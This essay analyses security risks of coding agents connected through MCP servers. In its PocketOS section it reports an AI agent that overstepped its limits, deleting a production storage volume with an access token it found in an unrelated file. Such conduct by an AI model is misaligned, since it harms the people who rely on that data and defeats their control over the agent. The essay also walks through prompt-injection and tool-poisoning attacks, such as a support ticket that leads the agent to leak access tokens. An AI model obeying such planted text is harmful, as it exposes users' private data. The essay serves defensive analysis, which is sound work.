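Before MCP, programmers copied information into the model by hand. In Chu's account of the protocol's origins, a Claude user would remember a Slack message that explained a problem, paste it into the conversation, then go back for the error logs. Chu argued that a model becomes much more useful once it can fetch such context itself and take actions in the systems that hold it. Chu wanted servers for sales, finance, law and education as well as programming, and imagined that models might one day write their own.

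Chu also warned that security and privacy matter more when an AI application can reach more outside systems and real data. But in the same talk, Chu advised founders to put 80% of their emphasis on more and better servers and 10% on security tools.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

That same month, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published an influential objection, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He argued that three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. A model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those in a web page or an email, so an attacker can trick an agent with all three into finding and sending out private data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although a misled agent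 could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

Willison objects that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. For example, a server for reading email gives the agent private data and text from strangers, and a second server that can open any web address gives it a way to send that data out. When researchers find a hole like this in a single product, its maker can usually close the route by which data leaves, but nobody does this for a combination that a user has put together.

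This is an objection to certain combinations, so Chu could accept it and still want more servers. But useful work often needs all three capabilities. A coding agent reads private code, consults documentation and bug reports written by strangers, and may have a terminal with internet access. Cursor's agent can therefore have all three capabilities before the user connects any MCP servers.

### The Supabase demonstration

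In July 2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how Cursor's agent could leak a database through the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts databases for developers. Willison (2025), in *8 posts tagged “cursor”*, wrote that one server supplied all three conditions in this attack.

In the demonstration, an application keeps customer support tickets in the same database as a private table of access tokens for other services. A developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets. The agent connects with a role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that normally decide which rows each user may see. It can therefore read the private table, and it can also write to the database.

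The attacker needs only the ability to file a support ticket, not access to Cursor. The attacker puts instructions for the agent in the ticket, and the agent reads them while carrying out the developer's request. The agent may then copy the access tokens into a new message on the same ticket, where the attacker can read them.

Supabase's server also has a read-only mode, which removes the third condition. The agent could still read the hostile ticket and the tokens, but it could not write the tokens to the database where the attacker would see them. An agent that can also open web pages or run terminal commands might still send them out that way. Willison still saw an enormous risk in a read-only connection, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. Supabase recommends read-only mode in its setup instructions, but users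 have to turn it on by adding a parameter to the server's address.

The case was a demonstration, and Supabase wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP. A leak could still have gone unreported, because a developer might not notice an extra message on a ticket. Supabase also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security. The rules do remain in force, but they made no difference here because the server used a role exempt from them.

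### How Cursor compared with other clients

Supabase's server was genuine, and the hostile text came from a customer. A server's developer can also put hostile instructions in a tool description, which is called tool poisoning. A harmless server can also become harmful later. In *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security firm Check Point, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor kept trusting an approved server after somebody changed its settings, until version 1.3 began asking for approval after every change.

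In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven MCP clients against tool poisoning in November 2025. They used four attacks, designed to make the agent read files containing credentials, log the user's activity, display a link with a misleading destination, or download and run a script. The table shows the total number of each verdict by client. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

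| Client and version | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
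| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, on default settings | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All four attacks succeeded on Cursor, two of them only under certain conditions. Cursor read the credential files only after the user had approved the tool, but it didn't warn the user of any risk. It ran the script only when explicitly told to, and it refused addresses that looked obviously suspicious.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. It says that every client except Gemini CLI used the same model, but its own list shows that Cursor ran on a default selection and Langflow on an older Claude model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the file-reading attack because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused it, so Cursor might have done better with that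 model. The client does seem to have some influence, however, since Claude Code and Claude Desktop used the same model and got different verdicts on two of the attacks.

The comparison gives one verdict for each of 28 pairings of client and attack, with no success rates over repeated runs. Models vary from run to run, so a success shows that an attack can work but not how often. The test is good evidence that Cursor 1.6.45 lacked dependable checks of its own against poisoned tools. But the results can't be used to rank today's clients, because Cursor has since reached version 3 and added a classifier that examines tool calls.

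Other agents shared Cursor's weakness. Huang and colleagues also describe MCPTox, a much larger test of 20 agents with 1,312 malicious cases, in which attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time.

### A deletion without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, Cursor's agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to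 erase the volume's backups too.

Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the same command and reports that Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. In the meantime, PocketOS had to run on a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived for cars at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

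The agent sent a command directly to Railway's API rather than through MCP, so disconnecting every MCP server from Cursor would not have stopped it. Willison's three conditions don't describe the case either, because it involved no hostile text or data theft. Crane relied heavily on the agent's written "confession", but a model's explanation after the fact is not a reliable record of why it acted.

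Abdelwahab argues that Railway's MCP server would have been safer. It lets users choose which projects an agent can reach, issues short-lived access, and leaves no token on disk for an agent to find. This supports wider use of MCP, because an agent with a terminal may otherwise use whatever credentials it finds. But Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since an agent can still call a permitted tool for a bad reason. Crane, who wrote before Railway's reply, thought the MCP server had the same weak permission system as the rest of Railway.

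### Narrower permissions

Limits on access would have worked well in both cases. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing Supabase's tokens into the ticket, and a token restricted to the test environment should have stopped it from deleting PocketOS's production volume. Neither safeguard requires the model to recognise that something is wrong. Railway offered tokens for single projects and environments, but Abdelwahab admits its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface, which limits the harm when permissions allow a mistake.

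Limiting only the server's permissions would protect less against the poisoned tools in Huang and colleagues' test, because the agent itself read the credential files. The limits would also have to cover the agent's file access and terminal.

An agent restricted to reading can't take the actions Chu had in mind. Supabase recommends connecting agents to development or anonymised databases, where they can still make changes, but concedes that many people who build software mainly by instructing an agent have only a production database.

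Cursor's settings have sometimes made it difficult to reach a reasonable compromise between automatic tool use and manual approval. In the forum post *Isolate MCP allowList from shell permissions*, a user wanted read-only MCP tools to run automatically while every terminal command still needed approval. The user found that Cursor tied the two settings together, except in a legacy mode.

### Approval and fatigue

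User approval could in principle stop all of these failures. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well refuse a request to read the table of access tokens. But this works only if the client requests approval and the user reads the request.

Clients differ in how often they ask the user to approve tool calls. For *ProdPilot* (2026), Khalid, Asif and colleagues connected the same MCP server to three editors on 14 September 2026. Cursor 3.20.17 asked for no approval, VS Code asked once for each tool, and Devin, formerly Windsurf, asked on every call. Two days later, with a different model selected, Cursor asked only once, before the first call. Each result comes from a single session, and Khalid and colleagues note that approval depends on the client's settings.

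One likely explanation is that the classifier in Auto-review mode let the calls run. Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* describes this mode as the default in version 3.6 and later. But Cursor also tells users in its security documentation that each MCP tool call still needs individual approval, so a user who relied on that documentation could wait for a request that never appears.

Asking users for permission more often might not help much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request that showed a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17%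 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also published the study to support making its classifier the default. But the gap is large, and Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval.

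Asking users to approve only important decisions may work better than asking them often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This supports Crane's proposal that deleting data should require a confirmation the agent can't complete, such as a reply by email or text message.

### Company lists and Amazon's registry

Another reason companies want control is that any employee can add a server. An administrator in the forum thread *Team managed MCP servers* called this a large security issue and asked for a list of permitted servers. Cursor now offers one on its Enterprise plan, along with controls for individual tools and network access, as Cursor's *Model and integration management* explains. GitHub's *MCP management* describes similar lists for its Copilot assistant and recommends setting them in a file that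 users can't override.

Such a list would help against the fake servers that Apiiro found on GitHub. It would probably have allowed Supabase's server, which was genuine, and would not have affected PocketOS, whose agent used no server. A company also can't rely on Anthropic's directory to draw up its list, because Anthropic reviews the entries but does not audit the servers' security, according to its *Control MCP server access for your organization*.

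James Hood of Amazon Web Services described a registry that Amazon uses to classify MCP servers by Willison's three conditions and to scan agents' configurations for risky combinations, the Agentic AI Foundation reports. Ordinary lists miss these combinations, because two servers that are acceptable separately can together supply all three conditions. The scan should flag Supabase's server when write access is on, but to be complete it also has to count the agent's own abilities, such as its terminal. It may then flag nearly every coding agent, and people would soon ignore its warnings as they do approval requests.

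Alex Salazar of Arcade proposed a stricter check at the same conference. A system outside the model would examine every request and allow only what both the user and the agent are permitted to do. Even if Crane was entitled to delete a production database, the check would have blocked an agent with permission only for the test environment. It would have helped PocketOS if the agent could not have bypassed it with a token from the disk.

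### Who should carry the burden

Willison wrote in 2025 that AI companies would not protect users who combine tools, so users had to avoid dangerous combinations themselves. Huang and colleagues want client developers to check tool descriptions and show all of a tool's inputs. Crane wants the services behind the tools to enforce the limits, because a model may not follow its instructions.

The companies accept some responsibility for security and leave the rest to others. Supabase said it was responsible for helping developers who have no security team, but it also relies on clients to ask for approval and on users to keep agents away from production data. Cursor describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails and tells customers to combine its allowlist with other controls. In a 2025 version of *Agent security*, Cursor had already written that it did not consider the allowlist a security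 control.

Users seem the least able to carry most of this burden. They would have to know what each server can read, who can write text that reaches it, and every way data could leave. The server's maker knows which operations are dangerous and can make the safer setting the default. Of the three programs involved, only the client has access to the full combination of tools. Safe defaults in both the server and the client would therefore protect more people than better warnings to users.

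### Filtering or containing prompt injection

A second disagreement is whether software can filter out hostile instructions, or whether developers must assume that some will succeed and limit the consequences. Supabase tried filtering by wrapping database results in warnings to the model and experimenting with classifiers, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a copy of a discussion on Hacker News, one participant compared filtering to cleaning up a stranger's code before running it with full trust. The participant noted that Cursor had only one model context, and suggested giving the tickets to one context and the database to another, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules.

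Filtering has since improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Anthropic models tested with the classifier on. The average success rate without it was 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex agent's automatic review mode, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

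These results are impressive, but the ten runs of each scenario are not independent attacks. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could adapt them to the current one. In another test by Apollo Research, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. None of these figures applies to Cursor's classifier, which is a different system.

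Willison has long argued that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the other 5%. In August 2026, he hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted independent confirmation, and preferred to run agents without access to anything harmful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT similarly uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing requests, and does not try to keep hostile text away from the model. OpenAI's security chief acknowledged that this removes some functionality and is not for everyone.

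Containment can also fail. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, city and employer from Claude despite rules limiting which web addresses it could open. Anthropic then removed the feature that made this possible. Developers can close such a gap once they find it, whereas a filter has to catch every new phrasing of an attack. Filters are still worth having, especially where the alternative is relying on a tired user, but an agent with access to a production database also needs containment because a single successful attack could leak the data.
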